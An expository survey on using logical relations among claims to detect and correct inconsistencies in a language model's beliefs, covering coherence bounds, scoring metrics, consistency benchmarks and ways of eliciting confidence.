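# Correcting a language model's judgment of one claim by its logical relations to other claims

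## What it means to correct one belief by others

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. With further training it can answer factual questions, but it usually answers each one separately, so its answers to related questions can contradict each other. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Macaw, a question-answering model. Macaw answers yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. At least one of these answers must be wrong, because if a sparrow is a bird and birds have feet, then a sparrow has feet. Several methods now use logical relations of this kind to revise a model's judgment of a claim, often without retraining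 the model.

The contradiction shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. Three claims, each true or false, allow eight combinations, and logic rules out only the one that Macaw gave. Changing any single answer removes the contradiction: sparrows might not be birds, birds might not have feet, or sparrows might have feet after all. A human reader picks the last change because he knows about sparrows. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about rational belief in general: rationality requires a person with contradictory beliefs to change them, but it might not specify how.

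A method of correction therefore needs something besides logic, usually the model's confidence in each answer. Suppose Macaw gave its two yes answers with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90 and its no with 0.60. A rule that overturns the least confident answer would change the no, which is the right correction. But if the confidence were 0.60 for the answer that a sparrow is a bird, 0.90 for the other yes and 0.95 for the no, the same rule would wrongly conclude that a sparrow is not a bird.

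### The basic terms

The target claim is the statement whose truth or probability is in question, here "a sparrow has feet". A model belief is the truth value or probability that the model gives a claim when asked, such as Macaw's answer of no. Confidence is the number between 0 and 1 that the model assigns to a claim being true. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) write a belief as a sentence, a label and a weight: "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. They treat the label "false" as belief in the opposite statement, so a model that answers no to "a poodle is a bird" counts as believing that a poodle is not a bird. If the weight on that answer is a probability of 0.9, the model's confidence that a poodle is a bird is 0.1.

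One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Rex is a poodle" entails "Rex is a dog", but "Rex is a dog" does not entail "Rex is a poodle", since he may be another breed. It also follows that if Rex is not a dog, he is not a poodle, an inference logicians call the contrapositive. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) defines entailment in terms of possible worlds and adds a graded version, in which the degree of entailment is one minus the total probability of the worlds where the first claim is true and the second false. If those worlds have a total probability of 0.05, the degree is 0.95. The graded version needs some care, because the degree is high whenever the first claim is improbable, even if the second claim is unrelated to it.

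Two claims contradict each other if they cannot both be true. "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Sweden" contradict each other, but both would be false if Oslo were in Denmark. By contrast, exactly one of a claim and its negation is true, so if "Oslo is not in Norway" is false, "Oslo is in Norway" must be true. Learning that Oslo is not in Sweden only rules out one alternative to Norway. A program that treated every contradiction as a negation would wrongly infer from this that Oslo is in Norway.

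Equivalent claims entail each other, as "Oslo is the capital of Norway" and "Norway's capital is Oslo" do. True/false beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together. Macaw's three answers are inconsistent, while "a sparrow is a fish" and "a sparrow has gills" are consistent even though both are false. Probabilities are coherent if together they obey the axioms of probability. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least five is incoherent, because any win by at least five points is also a win by at least one. This example comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), which calls coherence "consistency", as many computer scientists do. Many philosophers use "coherence" to mean that claims make one another more probable, which is better called mutual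 support.

### Whether a model's answers are beliefs

"Belief" here means a pattern of answers. For Kassner and colleagues, a system appears to believe that eagles are birds if it gives the same answer however the question is worded, and also answers correctly about what follows, for instance that eagles lay eggs. The closest philosophical account is dispositionalism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes as the view that to believe something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Dispositionalists disagree about whether these include dispositions to conscious experience.

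Researchers disagree about whether a language model's answers should be called beliefs. Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) argues that a simple question-answering system built on such a model does not, strictly speaking, have beliefs, because the model at bottom only predicts sequences of words. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explained that he was concerned with how people use words and had not meant to endorse a reductionist view. Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) objects that the argument from prediction confuses a system's goal with how the system reaches it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet they track the truth in some domains as a by-product. A model might likewise represent which sentences are true because doing so helps it predict text. The paper leaves open whether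 any model does this. It proposes four standards for counting an internal state as belief-like, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use by the model in producing its output.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a different objection. A false belief is defective because it is false, whereas nothing is wrong with imagining something false. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns only to predict text, so the standard for its internal states is how well they help with prediction. A false but simple picture of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text well. On this argument, a model that has only been pre-trained therefore has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Later training that rewards truthful answers can make truth part of the standard, and the resulting model may then have beliefs. The argument bears on how to describe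 an inconsistent model, which is irrational if the norms of rationality apply to it but merely inconsistent if they do not.

Correction can work without settling this dispute, as long as a model's answers are regular enough for one to carry information about another. Researchers can measure that regularity. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who defended talk of a raccoon's beliefs because it helps us accurately infer what the raccoon will do. Hase and colleagues tested models with about 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 25.8 per cent on a harder set. When a model correctly judged a fact such as "a viper is a vertebrate", it also correctly judged an entailed claim such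 as "a viper has a brain" 85.6 per cent of the time. But when a model rejected the entailed claim, it also rejected the original fact, as the contrapositive requires, only 16.5 per cent of the time. The high agreement in the first test may therefore come more from models knowing both facts than from any link between them.

These models were small by present standards, but larger models are not reliably better. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reports that in three families of models, larger members often did worse on tests of forward implication. More capable models did clearly better on another measure. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for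 a probability and others for a decision or a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer one hidden number per case, a degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons for the most capable models, but were markedly poorer for weak models. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the predictive value of all the other answers combined, which is encouraging for methods that begin by asking for one confidence. The test covers only single decisions about yes/no questions, and a sceptic could accept every result and still object to the word "belief".

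A model can support a claim strongly even when other claims it finds plausible would easily weaken that support. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo less stable. To measure a belief's stability, they take each of the other claims the model does not reject and check whether support for the belief stays above a threshold when the model takes that claim as given. Stability is the share of claims that pass, so 88 out of 100 gives 0.88. They estimated support and stability with probes, which are small classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. Across 12 models and three subjects, the strength of a belief accounted for less than half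 of the variation in stability. They then paired beliefs of similar strength and challenged the models three times, as a disagreeing user might. Support for the less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found lines of conversation that led models to reverse or suspend even elementary commitments, although some newer models resisted for longer.

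### The common procedure and its history

Most methods of correction share four steps. The program first asks the model for its confidence in the target claim, say "a sparrow has feet". It then generates related claims, perhaps "a sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow can perch", and asks for the model's confidence in each. Next it labels the relations between the claims, usually with a relation model trained to classify pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Last, it reconciles the confidences with the relations to get a revised judgment of the target. Some steps can be combined. For example, Yuan and colleagues prompt a model to write questions that stand in a chosen relation to the target, so generating a question also labels its relation.

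The argument about the sparrow has two premises, so a relation model that takes two sentences at a time does not receive all of it. The model must judge whether being a bird implies having feet, using what it learned about birds in training. Such rules are rarely strict. In one of their examples, Kassner and colleagues give the rule that a dog has a tail a weight of 0.8, and a method can break such a rule by incurring a penalty.

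The idea is older than language models. Kassner and colleagues trace it to John McCarthy, who in 1959 envisioned a program that would hold its beliefs as formal propositions and work out what follows from them. In the 1980s Johan de Kleer, and later Rina and Avi Dechter, worked on belief maintenance, which keeps a program's beliefs consistent as they change, while Judea Pearl studied reasoning under uncertainty. BeliefBank applied the idea to language models in 2021 by storing a model's answers as ordinary sentences and flipping those that clashed badly with others. ConCoRD, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced with the sparrow example, replaced hand-collected rules with a relation model's estimates, and later methods arranged generated claims in belief trees. In forecasting, where the claims are probabilities of future events, Yuan and colleagues report that early tests found models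 whose forecasts for an event and its negation did not add up to 1, and that Paleka and others proposed in 2024 to use such checks as a measure of quality, because they can be run at once while the outcome may be months away. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measured incoherence as a profit from arbitrage, and by then Yuan and colleagues were training a model to reconcile related forecasts.

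### How researchers score the results

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A confidence of 0.8 in a true claim gives (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a confidence of 0.6 in a false claim gives 0.36, so the score for the two is their average, 0.20. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score reflects differences that a yes/no count misses. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 make the same yes/no prediction. If the event does not occur, their Brier scores are about 0.30 and 0.90.

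Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of claims at that confidence that are true. For example, four in five of the claims given 0.8 should be true. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) warns that a lower calibration error does not always mean a lower Brier score. If five of ten claims are true, a model that gives every claim 0.5 has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.25. A model that gives the true claims 0.8 and the false ones 0.2 is underconfident, with a calibration error of 0.2, but its Brier score is lower, at 0.04, because it gives true claims higher confidence than false ones.

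AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only this ability to tell true claims from false ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If two true claims receive 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones receive 0.7 and 0.2, the true claim has the higher confidence in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four confidences leaves the AUROC unchanged but raises the Brier score from 0.175 to about 0.23.

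F1, a score for yes/no answers, is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of true claims that receive a yes). Kassner et al. and Mitchell et al. both report F1 because most claims in their shared test set are false. If 10 of 100 claims are true, a model that always answers no is right 90 per cent of the time but has an F1 of 0. A model that answers yes to 12 of those claims, 8 of them true, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.73.

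Both groups score consistency separately, as the share of applicable rules that the answers obey. The rule that birds have feet applies to the sparrow only if the model has called it a bird, so a model can also raise this score by denying that the sparrow is a bird.

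## What logic requires of a set of probabilities, and how far models fall short

A set of true/false beliefs either obeys a rule of logic or breaks it. When the beliefs are probabilities, the same rule limits how high or low the confidence in one claim can be, given the confidence in others. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, explained these limits using possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way things might be, so every claim is either true or false in it. The worlds' probabilities add up to 1, and the probability of a claim is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true.

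### Limits from a single relation

Every poodle is a dog, so "Rex is a dog" must be at least as probable as "Rex is a poodle". In general, if A entails B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). To be consistent, a model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Rex is a dog" must assign at most 0.6 to "Rex is a poodle".

If claims A and B contradict each other, they can't both be true, so P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1. If the probability that Rex is a beagle is 0.7, the probability that he is a poodle can be at most 0.3. The sum can be less than 1 because he may be neither. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must sum to exactly 1, and equivalent claims must have the same probability.

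A conjunction joins several claims with "and", and it is true only if all of them are. It entails each of the claims, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable one. Its lower limit comes from the worlds in which it is false, where at least one of the claims is false. These worlds have the largest total probability when no two claims are false in the same world, and that total is then the sum of the claims' separate probabilities of being false. For n claims with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the two limits are:

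max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n claims) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

These limits are implicit in the work of the nineteenth-century logician George Boole, and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in the twentieth century.

If a program splits a paragraph into ten claims and the model gives each a probability of 0.95, the probability that the whole paragraph is true can lie anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.95 if the claims are always true or false together, as they might be if they all depend on one source, and 0.50 if no two of them can be false together. If the claims are independent, it is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, but logic alone does not justify assuming independence. With twenty such claims the lower limit is 0, which is why an author can believe every sentence of a book and still expect it to contain a mistake (the preface paradox).

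### How doubt adds up over premises

Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, asks what someone should think about the conclusion of a valid argument if he thinks, but is not sure, that its premises are true. The limits above give an answer. If the premises together entail a target claim T, then T is at least as probable as their conjunction:

P(T) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ)]

The uncertainty of a claim with probability p is 1 − p. The philosopher Ernest Adams stated that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. Two premises at 0.95 therefore guarantee the conclusion a probability of at least 0.90, while ten such premises guarantee only 0.50.

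Adams's rule applies only when the premises entail the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of inferring that all swans are white from a thousand observations of white swans. All the observations could be certain and the conclusion still false, so the rule sets no lower limit on the conclusion's probability.

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "Rex is a poodle" and 0.8 to "poodles have curly coats", and a relation model has labelled the two together as entailing "Rex has a curly coat". The uncertainties are 0.1 and 0.2, so the target must have a probability of at least 0.7. If the model gives it 0.4, something is wrong, but there are several ways to put it right:

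- Raise the target to 0.7.
- Lower "poodles have curly coats" from 0.8 to 0.5, or "Rex is a poodle" from 0.9 to 0.6.
- Lower both premises by smaller amounts, as long as their uncertainties add up to at least 0.6.
- Reject the entailment, since Rex may be a poodle that has just been shaved.

Nothing in logic makes any of these better than the others. The last can also be a matter of degree. If the program treats "if both premises are true, Rex has a curly coat" as a third premise, the answers are coherent as long as that premise has an uncertainty of at least 0.3.

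Premises that entail a target claim can set only a lower limit on its probability. A low probability for "Rex is a poodle" puts no upper limit on the probability that Rex has a curly coat, because he may have one for some other reason. Upper limits come from claims that the target entails or contradicts. A program that checks whether a model is overconfident in the target therefore needs to ask about these claims as well as the premises.

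### Larger sets of claims

When several relations constrain the same target, a program can find the exact range of probabilities the target can have by using linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the probabilities of the possible worlds. They cannot be negative, they must add up to 1, and the probabilities of the worlds in which a related claim is true must add up to the model's confidence in that claim. The program finds the smallest and largest total probability for the worlds in which the target is true. If no set of world probabilities meets the constraints, the model's confidences are incoherent.

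We can solve a small case by hand if we replace "poodles have curly coats" with the strict rule "if Rex is a poodle, he has a curly coat". The rule is false only in the world where Rex is a poodle without a curly coat, so if the rule has a probability of 0.8, that world has a probability of 0.2. The worlds where Rex is a poodle have a total probability of 0.9, so the world where he is a poodle with a curly coat has the remaining 0.7. The worlds where he is not a poodle total 0.1, and he may or may not have a curly coat in those. The probability that he has a curly coat is therefore between 0.7 and 0.8.

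The computation this method requires grows very quickly with the number of claims. Twenty claims with no relations between them allow about a million worlds, and thirty allow over a billion. Relations rule out some of these worlds, but finding which ones is itself difficult. Deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that stays manageable as the set grows. Nilsson also noted that his approach needs a way to check whether a finite set of sentences is consistent, and for some richer logics no procedure can always do so.

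Checking claims two at a time takes less computation than checking them all together, but it misses some faults. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to each of the claims "a sparrow is a bird", "every bird has feet" and "a sparrow has no feet". Any two of these can be true together, so checking pairs finds nothing wrong. But all three can't be true, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2, and here they add up to 2.1. *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles* (2026) proves that checking pairs cannot certify a whole set as consistent. It also proves that the number of questions needed grows exponentially with the number of claims in the worst case. The paper's method uses a language model, which can make mistakes, to judge consistency, and repeatedly divides the set to find the smallest groups of claims that contradict each other. A repair must then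 drop at least one claim from each group. In the paper's tests, this method found many more contradictions than asking the model about all the claims at once, and its precision remained high.

### Measuring the violations

The simplest measure of inconsistency is the share of applicable constraints that a model's answers violate. Some benchmarks instead measure the share of question sets in which any answers conflict. Longer sets are more likely to contain a conflict, so these rates are not comparable with rates for single constraints.

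Counting violations also ignores their size. A model that gives "this is a poodle" a probability of 0.51 and "this is a dog" 0.50 breaks the same constraint as one that gives them 0.95 and 0.05. Graded measures instead record how far the probabilities are from satisfying the constraint.

| Relation | What coherence requires | Size of the violation |
|---|---|---|
| A entails B | P(A) ≤ P(B) | P(A) − P(B), if positive |
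| A and B contradict each other | P(A) + P(B) ≤ 1 | P(A) + P(B) − 1, if positive |
| B is the negation of A | P(A) + P(B) = 1 | Distance of the sum from 1 |
| Premises entail T | P(T) ≥ 1 − total uncertainty of the premises | Shortfall of P(T) below the limit |

In the curly coat example, the shortfall is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Researchers often report the average violation and the share above a tolerance such as 0.05 or 0.2. They may also keep the sign, which shows whether a model tends to give related claims too much probability or too little. These distances have a weakness near 0 and 1, where a model has little room to be wrong, so a model that answers confidently may look more coherent than a hesitant one.

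### Contradictions between yes/no answers

*Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* tests the yes/no version of the rule about premises. Its benchmark, ECF-Bench, contains 3,200 groups of questions about propositional logic, categories and chains of inference, with correct labels certified by an automatic theorem prover. When asked about each premise and the conclusion separately, seven models accepted the premises but denied the conclusion in 17 to 58 per cent of cases, depending on the depth and structure of the argument. Step-by-step reasoning reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Repeating the questions and reminding the model of the earlier premises cut GPT-4's rate from 18.7 to 9.1 per cent, but the reminder changes the test because the model no longer answers each question on its own.

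ConsistencyBench measures consistency over whole sets of related questions. It has 493 sets with 1,904 questions in six categories of formal and common-sense reasoning. A set might include questions about a conditional and its contrapositive. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure*, which introduced the benchmark, tested eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The best was GPT-4.1, which answered 83.0 per cent of the questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7 per cent of the sets. For every model, the gap between the two figures was between 36 and 57 percentage points.

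A good part of the gap arises because a model must get every question in a set right. The sets average just under four questions. If a model got 83 per cent of questions right and its errors were independent, it would get all the answers in such a set right about 49 per cent of the time, which is close to GPT-4.1's score. The result is therefore compatible with a model that answers each question fairly well but makes no use of the relations between them. That is a less dramatic fault than a special difficulty with logic, and correction has the most to offer such a model, because the correct answers in a set can expose the wrong one.

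The same researchers tried a repair called Consistency-Guided Decoding, which needs no training. A relation model checks the answers to related questions for contradictions, and the method then revises answers that clash. Across 17 models, it raised consistency on whole sets by 6.6 percentage points on average, and by 19.7 for GPT-4o. No model began above 46.7 per cent, so the average model still failed on at least 46 per cent of the sets after the repair. Accuracy also rose, by 2.8 points on average. That gain matters more here, because a method could also remove contradictions by changing correct answers to fit wrong ones.

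In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2025) show that a model can be consistent far more often than it is correct. They gave three small models extracts from knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as "Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam", and asked whether simple and compound statements were true. A model was consistent on "p and q" if its answer matched what followed from its separate answers on p and q. On one set of these "and" statements, Llama 2 7B was consistent 71 per cent of the time but correct only 26 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning the models (training them further on examples) to judge simple facts and statements with a single "and" or "or" raised average accuracy from 0.69 to 0.88 and average consistency from 0.74 to 0.88. But on one set of "or" statements, Gemma 2B became more accurate (0.75 to 0.88) and less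 consistent (0.98 to 0.87).

Ghosh and colleagues' test of negation is stricter than logic. To negate "Hanoi is the capital of Vietnam", they replaced Hanoi with a place in Iran and required the model to give opposite answers to the two statements. The two statements can't both be true, but they can both be false, so a model that rejects both is wrong about Hanoi but still consistent. This part of the study therefore counts some factual errors as inconsistencies.

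Another kind of benchmark tests whether models can recognise an inconsistent set of claims. This matters for correction because some methods use a language model to find the logical relations between claims. *LogiConBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast already scored above 95 per cent on older collections, including BeliefBank. For the new benchmark, a program builds a graph of linked logical formulas, samples two to five of them, works out which combinations of true and false are possible, and turns the formulas into English sentences. Fourteen models then had to judge whether a given combination was consistent, or to list all the consistent ones. For "the lamp is on" and "the lamp is on or the door is open", the only inconsistent combination of the four is the one in which the first statement is true and the second false.

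The strongest models did well at judging whether a single combination was consistent. Without worked examples, GPT-5 was right 87.5 to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the number of statements. Some weaker models gave the same answer most of the time. With five statements, Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised 95.1 per cent of the consistent combinations but only 2.4 per cent of the inconsistent ones, so it would be almost useless for finding contradictions. Listing every consistent combination was much harder. GPT-5 did best, but even after seeing three worked examples with their reasoning, it produced an exactly correct list only 34 per cent of the time on average, and 16 per cent of the time with five statements. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better. Still, given the difference between the tasks, it is probably better to use a model to judge small groups of claims and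 an ordinary program to search through the combinations.

The number of contradictions a program finds also depends on how it asks its questions. *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries* reports that four models contradicted themselves about twice as often when the configuration changed between related questions as when it stayed the same. A program that compares answers should therefore keep the configuration fixed. Otherwise, some of the contradictions it corrects will be caused by the changes in configuration.

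### Probabilities that do not fit together

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (September 2026) tested several of the probability rules on the same 160 items. Each item had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 items the labels were entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the other 60 were medical research questions with a positive, negative or inconclusive answer. For each label they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked which label was right, for a total of ten questions per item. Probability theory fixes the relations among the ten answers, so the test needs no answer key.

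The researchers compared Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, with the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B. Jev's probabilities that a label applies and that it doesn't should sum to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average. Jev's answers varied slightly between repeated requests, but the researchers estimated that this noise would produce a gap of only 0.013. Qwen's result depended on how they obtained the probability. When they took it from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" as the next word, the average gap was 0.293, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked the model to write down a probability, the gap was 0.122. The sum was too low on average with the first method, at about 0.74, and too high with the second, at about 1.05.

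A correction method that starts from next-word probabilities would thus find many more violations than one that starts from written probabilities, even with the same model and questions. Some of these violations come from how the model is asked for a probability, not from a conflict in what it has learned about the subject. The wording of the question may also matter. Li and colleagues described the same event as "not X" and as "Y or Z", and Jev's answers differed by 0.060 on average, about as much as its violation of the negation rule.

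The models' good results on negation did not extend to sets of three labels. Exactly one label applies, so the three probabilities should add up to 1 and average one third. Jev's separate probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and Qwen's next-word probabilities to 0.71. Jev's average for a single label was therefore 0.38, which shows a bias towards accepting such statements, and this can be detected without knowing which statements are true. Dividing the three probabilities by their sum makes them coherent, but it did not bring them closer to the probabilities Jev gave when asked to choose among the labels. The average difference was 0.091 before rescaling and 0.096 after.

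Jev's violations were also concentrated where it was unsure. The average gap was 0.142 for statements to which it gave a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 for those at the extremes. Qwen's next-word probabilities didn't show this pattern; the gaps were 0.296 and 0.272, respectively. Judging by coherence alone, the more confident of two clashing answers was therefore a better guide for Jev than for Qwen.

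*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* tested twelve models that had only been through pre-training, using the words with which they continued a sentence. Larger models often did worse. If "dog" is an acceptable way to complete "a golden retriever is a …", then "mammal" should be acceptable too. The researchers adjusted each word's probability for the number of plausible alternatives and calculated the probability that the rule held. To pass, a model had to exceed chance, which is 0.75 because a rule of the form "if A then B" holds in three of the four combinations of true and false. With probabilities of 0.9 for "dog" and 0.6 for "mammal", the rule fails with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 and holds with probability 0.64, which is below chance.

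The share of such tests that models passed fell from 79.7 per cent for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, to 45.2 per cent for one with 12 billion. It fell from 68.7 to 50.0 per cent in the Llama 3 family and from 82.8 to 64.1 per cent in Qwen3. Passing is a weaker requirement than coherence. A model that gives "dog" 0.10 and "mammal" 0.05 passes easily, although the broader claim has the lower probability, so a small model might score well by giving low probabilities to everything. Another of the paper's measures, which avoids this problem, also fell. The broader word had the higher probability in 64.7 per cent of cases for the smaller of the two Gemma models and 30.1 per cent for the larger.

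The decline does not necessarily mean that larger models reason worse, as the paper cautions. People usually call a golden retriever a dog and seldom a mammal, so a model that predicts text better may give "dog" a higher probability for reasons unrelated to truth. The test is most relevant to methods that take confidence from next-word probabilities. Size made little difference on negation, where each of the twelve models passed between 15.9 and 23.1 per cent of the tests.

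Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, also found that size alone did not help. They examined whether a model's beliefs stay the same as a line of reasoning gets longer. Every option in their multiple-choice questions was correct, so skill at finding the right answer could not affect the result. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency, but the models with this training also made more logical errors. Stronger models do better on other tests. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to almost exactly 1. In the best models, checking negation alone may soon reveal little to correct, but checking rules that connect three or more answers can still reveal errors.

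### Finding faults without an answer key

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used such rules to test models on questions whose answers nobody knows. Each check uses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, so a model whose answers are not related in that way has made at least one mistake. For example, a model that gave Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup had to give it at least a 50 per cent chance of surviving the group stage.

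Fluri and colleagues began with chess, where the best programs play far better than any human who might check their judgment of a position. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling does not change who is winning. The researchers made these changes to 200,000 positions and had them rated by Leela Chess Zero, a program whose ratings run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 per cent of positions and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent. A position should also keep roughly the same rating after the program's own recommended move. In one game between masters, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move that was a blunder, because it allowed White a mating attack. Once the move had been made, Leela gave Black no chance of winning.

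Large errors of this kind were rare. Letting the program search eight times as many positions before rating a board reduced the failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A search that evolved positions to produce disagreement found up to nine times as many failures as random sampling.

The answers to forecasting questions are also unavailable, at least until the events occur. The researchers put 380 such questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They took 279 of the questions from Autocast, a collection of forecasting questions, and created the rest themselves with some help from GPT-4. They tested whether forecasts stayed consistent when a question was negated or paraphrased, and whether forecasts of quantities that can only move in one direction did so. For example, the forecast world record for the 100 metres should not get slower over time. They also checked Bayes' rule,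 which requires P(A given B) × P(B) to equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both are the probability that A and B both happen. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2. They also tried telling the models to work out the opposite question first and answer the two together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4, told to consider the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
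| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Direction over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

The figures are the shares of strong violations. Random variation between answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations on paraphrases. GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessor except on Bayes' rule, but the rates in that row are not comparable with the others because the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 counts as 0.2. The last column, which is more informative about correction, shows that the instruction nearly eliminated strong violations of the rule it was aimed at, while the paraphrase results got slightly worse and the Bayes' rule results did not improve. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) built their measure of forecast quality on checks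 like these in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, and then asked again with altered criminal records. In 78 cases, or 5 per cent, the model denied bail but granted it when the record was worse. People may disagree about whether a given suspect should get bail, but nobody would defend both decisions.

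A violation proves that there is an error somewhere, provided that the questions really are related in the way the check assumes. The researchers checked their automatically generated paraphrases by hand for this reason. Passing the checks proves very little, because a chess program that rated every position 0 would pass all the chess checks, and a forecaster that answered 0.5 to every question would pass those for negation, paraphrase and Bayes' rule.

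## Generating related claims and finding how they are related

The tests in the last section used questions whose relations the researchers knew in advance. To correct a single claim, such as "Apple released the first iPhone in 2008", a program has to find related claims itself, determine how each one is logically related to the original claim, and get the model's confidence in each.

### Asking for a confidence

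One way to get a model's confidence in a statement is to calculate it from the model's next-word probabilities. BTProp, a method that builds a tree of claims around the target, does this (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*). The program writes "True or False?" before the statement, gets the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word, and divides the probability of "True" by the sum of the two. If they are 0.6 and 0.2, with the remaining 0.2 on other words such as "It", the confidence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75.

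The division hides the missing 0.2, which may mean that the model would not have given a verdict. Llama 3 8B sometimes replied that it needed more context. Hou and colleagues then told it to treat a statement as false if checking it required outside information. This instruction produces an answer every time, but it probably lowers the model's confidence in obscure true statements, because "False" now also covers statements the model can't judge.

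Next-word probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took five open models' answers to questions from four collections and computed the probability of each answer after different prompts. The average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the answer. The ranking changed too, with AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. These were probabilities of whole answers, so the effect on "True" and "False" may be smaller. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites studies in which next-word probabilities were well calibrated for yes/no and multiple-choice questions, but notes that most deployed models do not provide them.

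A program can instead ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the answers, and use the share of yes answers as the confidence. Eight yes answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.8. This works with any model, but it takes ten queries instead of one, and the confidence can only be a multiple of 0.1. It also gives a confidence of 1 to a misconception that the model repeats every time.

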